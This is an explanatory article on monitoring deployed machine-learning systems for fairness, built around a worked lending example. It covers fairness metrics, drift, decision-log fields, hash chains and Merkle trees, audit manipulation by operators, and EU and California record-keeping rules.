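# Fairness dashboards, audit logs and threshold alerts for deployed machine-learning systems: design and limitations

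## How fairness is monitored after a model goes live

Fairness monitoring repeatedly measures whether decisions made with a deployed machine-learning model turn out differently for different groups of people. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, public agencies to allocate benefits and online platforms to moderate content. Monitoring usually compares protected groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic covered by discrimination law or policy, such as sex or ethnicity. A monitoring system records each decision, regularly calculates how each group has fared, and alerts staff when the difference between groups exceeds a limit the organisation has set.

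A lender might decide 2,000 loan applications a week, 1,600 from people in group A and 400 from people in group B. In an ordinary week, it approves 800 applicants from group A (50%) and 168 from group B (42%). The difference is 8 percentage points, and group B's approval rate is 0.84 times group A's. A monitoring system starts from these figures, but deciding whether the lender treats group B unfairly requires much more information.

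### From one decision to an alert

Suppose this lender's model gives an applicant from group B a score of 0.64, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at or above the cut-off of 0.60, so this applicant gets the loan. In fairness monitoring, a threshold is the value of a fairness metric beyond which the monitoring system treats a result as a violation, which is different from the lender's cut-off.

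The lender's software now records each automated decision in a decision log, with its inputs, output, model version and time. The entry still lacks two facts that matter for fairness, the applicant's group and the outcome label. The lender may have to ask for the group or infer it. The outcome label records what later happened, in this case whether the applicant repaid. It takes months or years to arrive, and it never arrives for applicants the lender turned down. Each entry therefore needs an identifier so that the lender can match a late outcome to the right decision. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a monitoring design that matches delayed outcomes to old predictions this way.

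At the end of the week, the monitoring system gathers every entry in the monitoring window, the period or number of decisions over which it calculates a fairness figure. It counts applications and approvals for each group, finds the gap of 8 points and compares it with the threshold. If the lender has set the threshold at 10 points, nothing happens. At 12 points, the system would only send an alert. A person would then have to find out whether the gap is real and what caused it, and decide whether to repair a data feed, move the cut-off or take the model out of use. In medicine, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists among its unresolved problems whether and when a change in fairness warrants pausing a clinical tool.

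Commercial products follow the same sequence at different speeds. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example in which the software calculates the difference in favourable predictions every two days and checks it against an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. IBM's *Calculating fairness* describes an hourly calculation over the last N logged records, where the customer chooses N and the threshold. IBM's software also switches the recorded group in logged cases (from female to male, say), runs them through the model again and includes the results in its calculation, so its figure combines real and hypothetical decisions. Amazon has since closed its packaged product to new customers and now directs them to open-source components, which they use to calculate selection and error rates for each group and set their own limits on the differences between groups.

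The lender needs a dashboard, alerts and an audit log. A dashboard shows charts, such as each group's weekly approval rate, and helps only while someone is looking at it. An alert is a message sent when a figure crosses its threshold, so the risk team learns of a 12-point gap even if nobody has opened the dashboard for months. An audit log is a record of decisions that the organisation keeps so that someone other than its operator can check what happened, and it is usually protected against later changes. If an applicant complains about a refusal two years later, the investigator needs the entry for that applicant, and a chart of weekly averages will be of little use.

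### The fairness figures

The table gives the figures that monitoring systems calculate most often. For the lender, a "repayer" is an applicant who repays or would have repaid if given a loan, and a "defaulter" is one who does not repay or would not have.

| Figure | Formula | The lender's ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved applicants in the group ÷ all applicants in the group | A: 800 ÷ 1,600 = 50%; B: 168 ÷ 400 = 42% |
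| Selection-rate gap | selection rate of A − selection rate of B | 50% − 42% = 8 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group | 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 |
| Error-rate gap, true positives | (approved repayers ÷ all repayers) in A − the same in B | needs outcome labels |
| Error-rate gap, false positives | (approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters) in A − the same in B | needs outcome labels |
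| Calibration by group | among people in group g with score s, the share who repay = s, for every s and every g | needs outcome labels |

Researchers call the selection-rate gap demographic parity difference. With more than two groups, software usually reports the difference between the highest and lowest rates, as explained in *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. The impact ratio divides the lower of these rates by the higher, following the formula in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), which governs software for screening job candidates. People often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, after a rule of thumb from US employment law. When approvals are rare, the gap can be small even if the relative difference between groups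 is not. If a lender approved 5% of group A and 4.2% of group B, the ratio would be 0.84 and the gap would be 0.8 percentage points.

A ratio can also look good when the rates behind it are poor. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a tool that sets separate cut-offs for each group to models that predict loan defaults. Before the correction, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.973, close to perfect equality. But the corrected model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter. The original had flagged fewer than 4% overall, and the true default rate was 20%. Anyone who monitors the ratio should also monitor the rates used to calculate it.

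Error-rate gaps compare groups among people who had the same outcome. Equalized odds, a common fairness criterion, requires the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates to be zero or near it, and Fairlearn reports only the larger of the two. Calibration measures whether scores match how often the outcome occurs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why scores should be calibrated within each group. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one group and a 60% chance in another, people using the scores would have an incentive to treat equal scores differently depending on the group.

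Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when groups differ in their true outcome rates and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated within each group and also give repayers the same average score in both groups and defaulters the same average score in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that under those conditions, no score with any predictive value can have more than one of these properties across groups: the same spread of scores, the same spread among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

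A lender can approve two groups at different rates even when its error rates are the same for both. Suppose that 80% of group A's applicants and 64% of group B's would repay, and that the lender approves 60% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. Both error-rate gaps are zero, but the lender approves 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 50% of group A and 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.10 = 42% of group B, a selection-rate gap of 8 points. Among approved applicants, about 96% of group A and 91% of group B repay. If 80% of both groups would repay, the same 8-point gap would mean that the lender's error rates differed between the groups. The selection-rate gap alone can't distinguish these cases, and a lender that monitors all of these gaps should expect some of them to persist.

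*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-off was often smaller than the impossibility theorems imply. Several fairness gaps can be small at the same time. But Kleinberg and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate fairness, so a lender can push all of its gaps towards zero only if the groups' repayment rates are close or the predictions are nearly perfect.

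### Why the figures move when the model does not

The gap can grow even if the lender doesn't change its model. Researchers use the term "drift" for changes over time in the people, data or outcomes that a deployed model encounters, and the simplest form is a change in who applies. Suppose that 300 of group B's 400 weekly applicants come through branches, where the lender approves 46% of them, and 100 come through an online broker, where it approves 30%. The lender then approves 138 plus 30 applicants, the usual 168. After the broker runs an advertising campaign, group B's applicants split evenly between the two routes, and approvals fall to 92 plus 60, or 152 (38%). The gap is now 12 points and the impact ratio 0.76, although the model treats applicants from each route as it did before.

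Cut-offs are part of the lender's policy, and a manager can change them quickly. Suppose the lender runs short of funds and raises its cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65. If 80 of group A's usual approvals and 28 of group B's fall between those scores, the approval rates drop to 45% and 35%. Group A loses a tenth of its approvals and group B a sixth, because a larger share of group B's successful applicants, including the Tuesday applicant with 0.64, scored just above the old cut-off.

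A change in a data feed is harder to spot. A credit bureau might start to record a missing employment history as zero instead of leaving it blank. If missing histories are more common in group B, that group's scores will fall overnight. The paper *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* lists data drift and unexpected upstream data changes among the problems its checks should detect.

Staff also change their behaviour. A score is often only one input to a person's decision, as Kleinberg and colleagues note of courts and hospitals. If loan officers begin to overrule the model more often for one group, approval rates diverge even though the scores have not changed. A log that records the model's recommendation but not the officer's final decision will not show this.

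A lender's past decisions can also affect its later ones. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that approves two groups at equal rates at launch. Its decisions then feed into applicants' credit scores. Over time, one group's scores fall, and the fixed cut-off excludes more of its members.

The best evidence of such drift in real data comes from surgery. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The study trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then ran them unchanged on the next ten years of records and measured their performance every quarter. The models began 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and the gap widened in all three. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients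 than for White patients. Its calibration, however, became more similar for men and women, so a hospital's judgment of whether the model had become less fair between the sexes would have depended on which measure it tracked. The study was retrospective and doctors had not acted on the models' predictions, so it shows drift in the predictions but not how much that drift would have affected treatment.

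Evidence from lending is more limited. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that the selection-rate gap by race moved between about 0.01 and 0.03 across test years while the model design stayed constant. These changes are small, and the largest occurred in a recession that the study simulated.

Updating the model does not reliably fix the problem. Davis and colleagues also ran versions that they recalibrated whenever overall performance declined. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its starting point in the readmission model, but in the pneumonia model it did not reduce that gap and it undid the narrowing of the calibration gap. Men made up about 91% of the cases, so an update fitted to the whole population mostly reflected the data from men.

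### Monitoring compared with a single audit

An audit before launch measures the model once, on the data available that day. Narla describes how, after a credit model passes, the lender may retrain it or start to serve a different mix of regions. The selection-rate gap can then widen past the limit that would have blocked the launch while overall accuracy holds steady, and no alert goes out because nothing is measuring the gap.

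Repeating the audit helps, but a gap can go undetected between audits. The New York City rule bars an employer from using a screening tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The lender in the example makes 104,000 decisions a year. With yearly audits, a gap that opened a week after one audit could affect nearly all of those decisions before anyone measured it again. Weekly checks would give staff about 50 chances to detect it in that time.

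A careful lender would use audits as well as monitoring, because audits have strengths that monitoring lacks. The New York rule requires the auditor to have no stake in the tool or its vendor and the employer to publish the selection rates and impact ratios, whereas organisations usually keep the results of their own monitoring private. An audit can also use test data when there are too few real decisions to analyse, so it is the only check available before the first applicant arrives.

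Monitoring practice is still unsettled. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on workshops with practitioners and quotes their repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after launch.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a monitor as a function that reads outcomes one at a time and returns an interval that contains the fairness figure with high confidence. This interval is easy to calculate for decisions already in the log. But they show that no such monitor can exist for long-run fairness without assumptions about how the world changes, because a process that has produced the same result a million times may switch to the opposite on the next. Fifty weeks without an alert at the lender are good evidence about those weeks, but extending that evidence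 to the next week assumes that applicants, data, cut-offs and staff will stay roughly the same.

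## What decision logs record and how they are protected

After fifty weeks without an alert, the lender can confirm its figures only if the decision log still holds the data behind them. Engineers often design logs to trace software faults, and a log that does this well may still be useless for checking fairness. It can record that the scoring service ran normally but omit whom the lender turned down and which cut-off it used.

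### What one entry needs

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, lists the usual parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a label for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. These parts suit any event, but a fairness calculation also needs specific facts about the decision. The table shows an entry for the group B applicant who scored 0.64, and what the lender loses if it leaves a field out.

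| Field | Sample entry | What the lender cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ID | D-48213 | Match a missed repayment in 2028 to this decision, or notice that it counted one application twice |
| Time | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 10:42 UTC | Put the decision in the right monitoring window |
| Model version | 3.2 | Tell whether a gap opened when a new model went live |
| Data version | Credit bureau feed, 9 November | Trace a fall in scores to a change in the feed |
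| Inputs | Income 31,000; employment history blank; applied at a branch | Run the model again, or compare branch applicants with broker applicants |
| Score | 0.64 | Check calibration, or work out the effect of a different cut-off |
| Cut-off applied | 0.60 | Separate a change of policy from a change in the model |
| Model output | Approve | See what the model recommended before anyone intervened |
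| Human override | None | Find out whether officers overrule the model more often for one group |
| Final action | Loan offered | Calculate the selection rate that applicants actually faced |

The entry leaves out the applicant's group and the outcome label on purpose. The lender stores both separately, under the same decision ID.

The score and the cut-off matter most when a gap widens. In the week when the lender raised its cut-off to 0.65, approvals fell in both groups. An analyst who has both fields can apply the old cut-off to that week's scores. Approval rates then return to their usual levels, so the new cut-off explains the whole change. Without the scores, the analyst has only a list of approvals and refusals, which would look much the same whether the cause was a higher cut-off, a new model or riskier applicants.

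A version number is useful only if the lender can still run that version, so the lender needs to keep the model file and the code that prepares the data. The log should also hold the inputs as the model received them. If the credit bureau sends a blank employment history and the lender's software turns it into a zero, a log that stores only the blank won't show the cause of the low score.

The ISO/IEC draft tells organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. This is sensible for faults and attacks, since logging takes storage and can slow a system down, but it works badly for fairness because calculating a selection rate requires counting every decision, including uneventful approvals. If the lender logged only refusals because it considered them the risky events, it would know that it refused 800 people from group A and 232 from group B, but it could not calculate either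 group's approval rate.

### People the model never saw and decisions it did not make

A log that begins with the model's score omits people who drop out before they are scored, so it can't show the selection-rate gap among everyone who started an application. Suppose the lender's website first asks a few questions and turns some visitors away. In one week, 1,680 people from group A and 500 from group B start an application, 1,600 and 400 get past the questions, and the lender approves the usual 800 and 168. The selection-rate gap is 8 percentage points among the people the model scored, but 14 points among everyone who started (47.6% against 33.6%).

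The lender can fix this by giving each application an ID when the person opens the form and logging every point at which someone leaves. It cannot log people who never saw its advertisement, so to learn about them it has to look at data on who received the advertisement or compare its applicants with the population it serves. California's 2025 rules on automated employment decisions cover software that directs job advertisements to particular groups as well as software that screens applicants, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025).

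Loan officers can change the result after the model has run. Suppose the model recommends approving 800 people from group A and 184 from group B, rates of 50% and 46%. Officers then refuse 16 of those 184 and follow every other recommendation, so the gap in approval rates grows from 4 percentage points to 8. The log needs to record the recommendation, the final action, the officer's identity and a reason, because a biased model needs a different remedy from a few officers who distrust applicants from one neighbourhood. The ISO/IEC draft lists a user override as an example of an event type and allows both people and software to create entries.

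The log should also record later events, such as an applicant declining the offer, appealing, or repaying the loan. If the lender reverses a refusal on appeal, it should add a new entry with the same decision ID and leave the original unchanged. Overwriting the refusal would make the first decision look better than it was and hide which group had to appeal more often.

### Decisions that take several steps

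One log entry per decision is enough when a single model turns a row of data into a score, but not when a language model, or an agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses other software), handles the application. An agent might read the applicant's bank statements, look up an address, use a second model to estimate income and then write a recommendation. Suppose it misreads a statement in an unfamiliar format and records an income of zero, and the application is refused. An investigator who has only the last step would find nothing wrong, because the refusal is reasonable for someone with no income. The error will also widen the gap if more people in group B bank with foreign institutions.

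Each step an agent takes needs its own entry, with a step number and the decision ID that all the steps share. The entry should hold the exact instructions and documents the model received, its version and settings, any software it called, what that software returned, and the model's output. If the agent tried three times and used the third answer, the log should include the first two as well. Outputs should be kept because running the model again may not reproduce them. A language model can answer the same request differently, and a supplier may retire or change the version behind a hosted service. The model's written explanation is also worth keeping, but it may not describe what drove the recommendation.

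The ISO/IEC draft names handoffs between AI systems as a source of log data. It requires organisations to make events traceable to one another where this is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. It also allows a logging component to be outside the AI system. This design is safer for agents because the software that passes each request to the agent's tools can record what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account.

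### Making later changes visible

Anyone who relies on an old log needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. A manager might want to change a refusal to an approval after a complaint, or an engineer might alter old data in a well-meant cleanup. Four measures make such changes hard to hide, and each covers a weakness in the one before.

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but blocks edits and deletions until a set date. It prevents accidental changes and most casual tampering. An administrator with sufficient permissions may still be able to turn the setting off, or copy the log to new storage with a few entries altered.

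A hash chain exposes tampering with the log. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and a small change in the text gives a completely different string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

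A toy hash chain is easy to check by hand. Each decision becomes a three-digit code, the score's two decimal digits followed by 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal, so an approval with a score of 0.64 becomes 641. Each decision's hash is the last three digits of 37 times the sum of its code and the previous hash.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score 0.64, approved | 641 | (641 + 0) × 37 = 23,717 | 717 |
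| 2: score 0.58, refused | 580 | (580 + 717) × 37 = 47,989 | 989 |
| 3: score 0.71, approved | 711 | (711 + 989) × 37 = 62,900 | 900 |

If someone later changes entry 2 to an approval, its code becomes 581 and its hash becomes 026, which no longer matches the stored 989. The hash of entry 3 also changes, from 900 to 269, although nobody edited entry 3. Anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. A forger could easily alter an entry without changing its hash under this toy function, but not under SHA-256.

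But a forger who controls the whole log can also replace the stored hashes. The altered chain then ends in 269 and is internally consistent, so only someone who knows that it used to end in 900 can detect the change.

The lender therefore needs to store the latest hash with someone else. It can send the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service receives only the hash, so it gets no information about the applicants. From then on, the lender can't change any earlier entry without contradicting the signed record. It can still rewrite entries made since the last timestamp, so timestamping every hour leaves far fewer entries open to tampering than timestamping every month.

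To verify a single decision in a chain, the auditor must recalculate every link from that entry to the latest timestamp, which is slow and requires seeing all the entries in between. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With four entries, the software hashes each one, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then combines those two results into a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lender shows the auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, without revealing anyone else's application. The auditor calculates upwards from these and checks that the result equals the root. The proof needs 11 hashes for the lender's 2,000 weekly decisions and 17 for a year's 104,000. Browsers use the same structure to check public logs of website security certificates.

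These measures protect entries only after the software has written them, so they do nothing about entries that were false from the start or never made. Suppose the software fails to log 40 of group B's refusals. The log then shows 168 approvals out of 360, a rate of 46.7%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.3, even though every hash is correct. The omission could also be accidental. If the logging service fails when traffic is heaviest, and that traffic comes from a broker's advertising campaign, most of the missing entries will be for the broker's customers. The ISO/IEC draft calls for documentation of what a system does when its log memory overflows, which is worth checking for this reason.

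An auditor has to compare the log with a record that someone else made to find missing entries. The credit bureau has a record of how many searches the lender requested that week, the accounts department of how many loans it paid out, and the post room of how many refusal letters it sent. Consecutive application numbers help if a system other than the model's own issues them, because a gap then needs an explanation. The lender could also give each applicant a receipt containing the hash of their entry, so they can check that it appears under the published root. In the EU, online platforms send their reasons for moderation decisions to a public database, which outsiders can compare with a platform's own figures.

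### How an operator can mislead an auditor

An operator doesn't need to forge a log to give a false impression. It can show an auditor one model and then use another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. In their setting the auditor checks the model's decisions on a limited number of cases. The company may afterwards deploy any model that gives the same answers on those cases, and it picks the one with the widest selection-rate gap. They proved that, whichever cases the auditor picks, the company can widen the gap by at least

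(N − B) ÷ s

whenever N is larger than B. Here B is the number of cases the auditor checks and s is the size of the larger group. N counts the decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other.

In the lender's ordinary week, N is 800 + 168 = 968 and s is 1,600. If the auditor checks 500 of the 2,000 applications, the lender can still widen the gap by at least (968 − 500) ÷ 1,600, or 29 percentage points, from 8 to 37. To rule this out, the auditor would have to check all 968 of those decisions, nearly half the week's total.

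That calculation assumes the auditor can concentrate on the decisions the lender would want to reverse. Auditors usually also want a sample that reflects the model as a whole, which makes them easier to deceive. If the auditor takes 250 people from each group and wants the gap in the sample to be within 2 points of the true gap, the room for manipulation rises to at least 43 points, according to a second formula that Verma and colleagues derived for balanced samples. It rises because the auditor uses many of the 500 checks on decisions that the lender had no reason to change.

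These theoretical figures describe a worst case, in which the company has a model flexible enough to memorise any set of answers and wants to discriminate as much as possible. Few lenders would have that aim. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap widened by less than the theoretical figure. Larger audits reduced the effect but did not remove it. The result limits what a one-off test can prove about an operator that wants to cheat, but it is little evidence of how many operators want to.

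Auditing the decision log closes this loophole because the log holds live decisions made with whatever model the lender actually used. But the lender could still mislead the auditor if it chooses which entries the auditor sees. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites research showing that a company can fool auditors by publishing a biased sample of its own data as proof of fairness.

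A small sample makes it easy to hide the disparity. From the week's log, the lender could pick 160 people from group A, 80 of them approved, and 40 from group B, 20 of them approved. Both approval rates would be 50%, giving an impact ratio of 1.0, while the true ratio is 0.84. A statistician would have no grounds to call this sample rigged, because a random draw of 40 people from group B would contain about 17 approvals on average, and nearly one draw in five would contain 20 or more.

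In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) treated this trick as the optimisation problem of finding the data closest to the real data that still passes a set impact ratio. They also developed tests that a supervisory authority can use to check whether a submitted sample could plausibly be a random draw from the operator's full dataset. The authority must have a right to see the full dataset, because the tests compare the sample with it.

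The hashes from the previous section offer a simpler defence. The lender first publishes the root of the week's Merkle tree. The auditor then picks entry numbers at random, and the lender hands over those entries with their proofs. The lender cannot choose the sample, and it cannot adjust the entries because the root fixed them before it knew which ones the auditor would want. Verma and colleagues report earlier findings that an auditor's private information can reduce manipulation under certain conditions, but that the audit is vulnerable if the company has the same information. For instance, an auditor who already knows how the lender treated fifty applicants can look for them in the log.

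### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

Some lenders will refuse to show an auditor their model or their customers' data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lender could use one to prove that its model meets a fairness limit while keeping the model secret.

The most obvious way to do this is to take a test dataset and prove, case by case, that the secret model produced the stated decisions, but that takes a great deal of computing. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that calculates a fairness measure from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases. It produced proofs between 3.1 and 1,789 times faster than the alternatives, depending on the size of the model and the dataset. For a model with 47 million parameters, a proof took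 343 seconds, so a lender that updates its model once a month could easily produce one for each update.

The proof's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the computation it requires. *FairZK* measures the model rather than any particular set of decisions, so its proof would not change if a data feed broke, if officers began to overrule the model for one group, or if the lender raised its cut-off after the model had produced its scores. The lender also has to show that the model in the proof is the one it uses. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model in advance, but tying each live decision to that fingerprint would require a further proof for every applicant, which is the computation that *FairZK* avoids. These proofs suit a company that needs to certify a secret model before launch, but they cannot replace a log of what happens afterwards.

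### Keeping records without exposing people

A good fairness log is also a dangerous collection of personal data. A lender's log, for example, links people's incomes, debts and loan refusals to their ethnicity or sex, and the lender may need to keep it for years. Most organisations can reduce the danger by splitting the data up.

The decision log should identify applicants only by a pseudonym, such as D-48213, and the lender should store the list linking pseudonyms to names separately. Group data goes into a third store, under the same pseudonyms. Once a week the monitoring software reads the decision log and the group store, then sends the risk team the number of applicants and approvals in each of the two groups. The risk team sees no individual records. Loan officers cannot access the group store, so they cannot use group data in their decisions. An investigator handling a complaint can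 open that applicant's entry, and the system records the access.

Pseudonyms offer limited protection, because a postcode, birth date and income may be enough to identify someone. Small groups cause a similar problem in the weekly counts. If a branch had one applicant from a group and refused that person, a table of refusals by branch and group reveals the decision to anyone who knows who applied.

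European law now requires much of this design where organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU's AI law, which provides a legal basis for such use under strict conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must use security measures that include pseudonymisation, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this leaves little room for an outside auditor to examine individual group records. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

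The deletion rule fits a one-off correction better than continuous monitoring. If the lender repairs its model in March and deletes the group data behind the repair, it cannot test in June whether a different fairness figure would have shown the problem sooner. The lender should save the four counts for each week before deleting the data, so that it can still recalculate the gap and the impact ratio years later. Those counts are not enough to check calibration or error rates, or to make an unplanned comparison of branch and broker applicants.

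Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so the usual way to allow deletion is to keep personal data out of the chain. For each entry, the software stores the applicant's record in an ordinary database with a long random number, and puts only the hash of the two into the chain. When the record is due for deletion, the lender deletes both it and the random number. The hash stays, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can recover the record from it. The random number is needed because someone could otherwise hash every plausible combination of income, score and decision until one matched.

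### What the law requires

The main duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants or deciding on public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it, though a lender that builds its own model is both.

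Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, *Record-keeping*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after launch, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The Act lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, as VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. A lender could plausibly meet Article 12 with a log that omits the cut-off, and would then struggle to explain a widening gap.

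Article 19, *Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the online guide *Record Keeping*. Six months is too short for many of the fairness figures. A borrower may default after two years, and a lender that kept its logs for only six months could not match the default to the logged decision. The words "suits the system's purpose" arguably require a lender to keep them longer. Article 19, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, also requires financial institutions that are providers to keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so that law may matter more to them than the six-month minimum.

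Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a system for monitoring them after launch. The Commission was due to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the European Union's 2026 regulation removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers flexibility but will make it harder for regulators to compare lenders' monitoring.

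The same regulation postponed the main duties, in Articles 12, 19 and 26, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the start date of Article 72, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the article has little practical effect until those rules apply.

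Many systems will still be exempt in December 2027, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would have no logging duty under these articles. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

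Two standards should eventually explain how to meet Article 12. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, whose draft supplied the list of log fields above. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds what the Act specifically requires. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the earlier stage of public enquiry. A standards catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

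The standards may not produce logs that are useful for checking fairness. The ISO/IEC draft lists the detection of unwanted bias among the events that should trigger a log entry, so a fairness alert would be recorded. But in VDE's summary, the information a log must contain is mostly about errors (codes, severity, failed operations and recovery attempts). A lender that wants to recalculate its approval rates will itself have to add fields such as the cut-off and the final action.

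California's rules for employers are stricter on retention and have applied since 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced that employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, up from two. The four years run from the date of the record or of the personnel action, whichever is later, as *AI and Employee Data* (2026) explains. If an employer scores an applicant in January and rejects them in March, it must keep the score until March four years later.

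The California rules also cover more data. The passages that Data Protection Report quotes from the regulation include selection criteria, the automated system's input and output data, and data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. These categories closely match the table of fields at the start of this section, with the cut-off as one of the selection criteria. Under the rules, the evidence in an applicant's discrimination claim may also include whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. A log that records only alerts would not show that response.

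## Finding out which group each person belongs to

Every figure for the lender so far depends on knowing which 400 of its 2,000 weekly applicants belong to group B. Many lenders don't have this information. An organisation can ask people (self-report), look them up in another dataset (linkage), or infer their group from details such as name and address (proxy labels). It can also submit pairs of test applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, which requires no group data.

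| Method | What the lender can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Gaps among applicants who answered | Gaps among applicants who did not |
| Linkage | Gaps among applicants who appear in both datasets | Gaps among everyone else |
| Proxy labels | An estimate of the gaps among nearly all applicants | The exact gap, or how any one person identifies |
| Paired test inputs | Whether a sign of group membership changes the model's decision | Gaps between real groups of applicants |

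### Asking people directly

Self-report is the most accurate source for characteristics such as ethnicity, which depend largely on how people identify, but many people don't answer. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that LinkedIn had self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. LinkedIn concluded that results from these members would not hold for the rest, because different kinds of members choose to answer for different reasons. It considered adjusting the survey statistically but did not believe the adjusted figures would be reliable enough to guide decisions.

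A low response rate does not always distort the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose the lender asks applicants for their group after telling them its decision, and in both groups 75% of approved applicants and 50% of refused applicants answer. The data then show approval rates of 60% for group A (600 of 1,000) and 52% for group B (126 of 242). Both are higher than the true rates of 50% and 42%, but the gap is still 8 percentage points.

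Now suppose that only 25% of group B's refused applicants answer, perhaps because they suspect that they were refused because of their ethnicity. The data then contain 126 approvals among 184 people from group B, or 68%, and group B's approval rate appears to be 8 points higher than group A's. The lender can reduce this problem by asking applicants their ethnicity before it decides. It can also compare the approval rates of everyone who answered and everyone who did not, since it knows the decision in both cases. In this example it approved 61% of those who answered and 30% of those who did not, which is a clear sign that those who answered are not representative of all applicants.

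*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that readers of an audit with missing labels need to know how much its results would vary even with no labels missing. Otherwise they can't tell whether a changed result reflects the missing labels or ordinary noise.

Some demographic data arrive too late for regular monitoring. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million US primary-care patients whose race or ethnicity eventually reached a national registry. This information arrived late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half. A check run immediately after the first quarter of 2018 would have lacked race data for 41% of that quarter's patients. Patients with late data were older, visited more often and were less healthy, so early checks underestimated how common most conditions and tests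 were.

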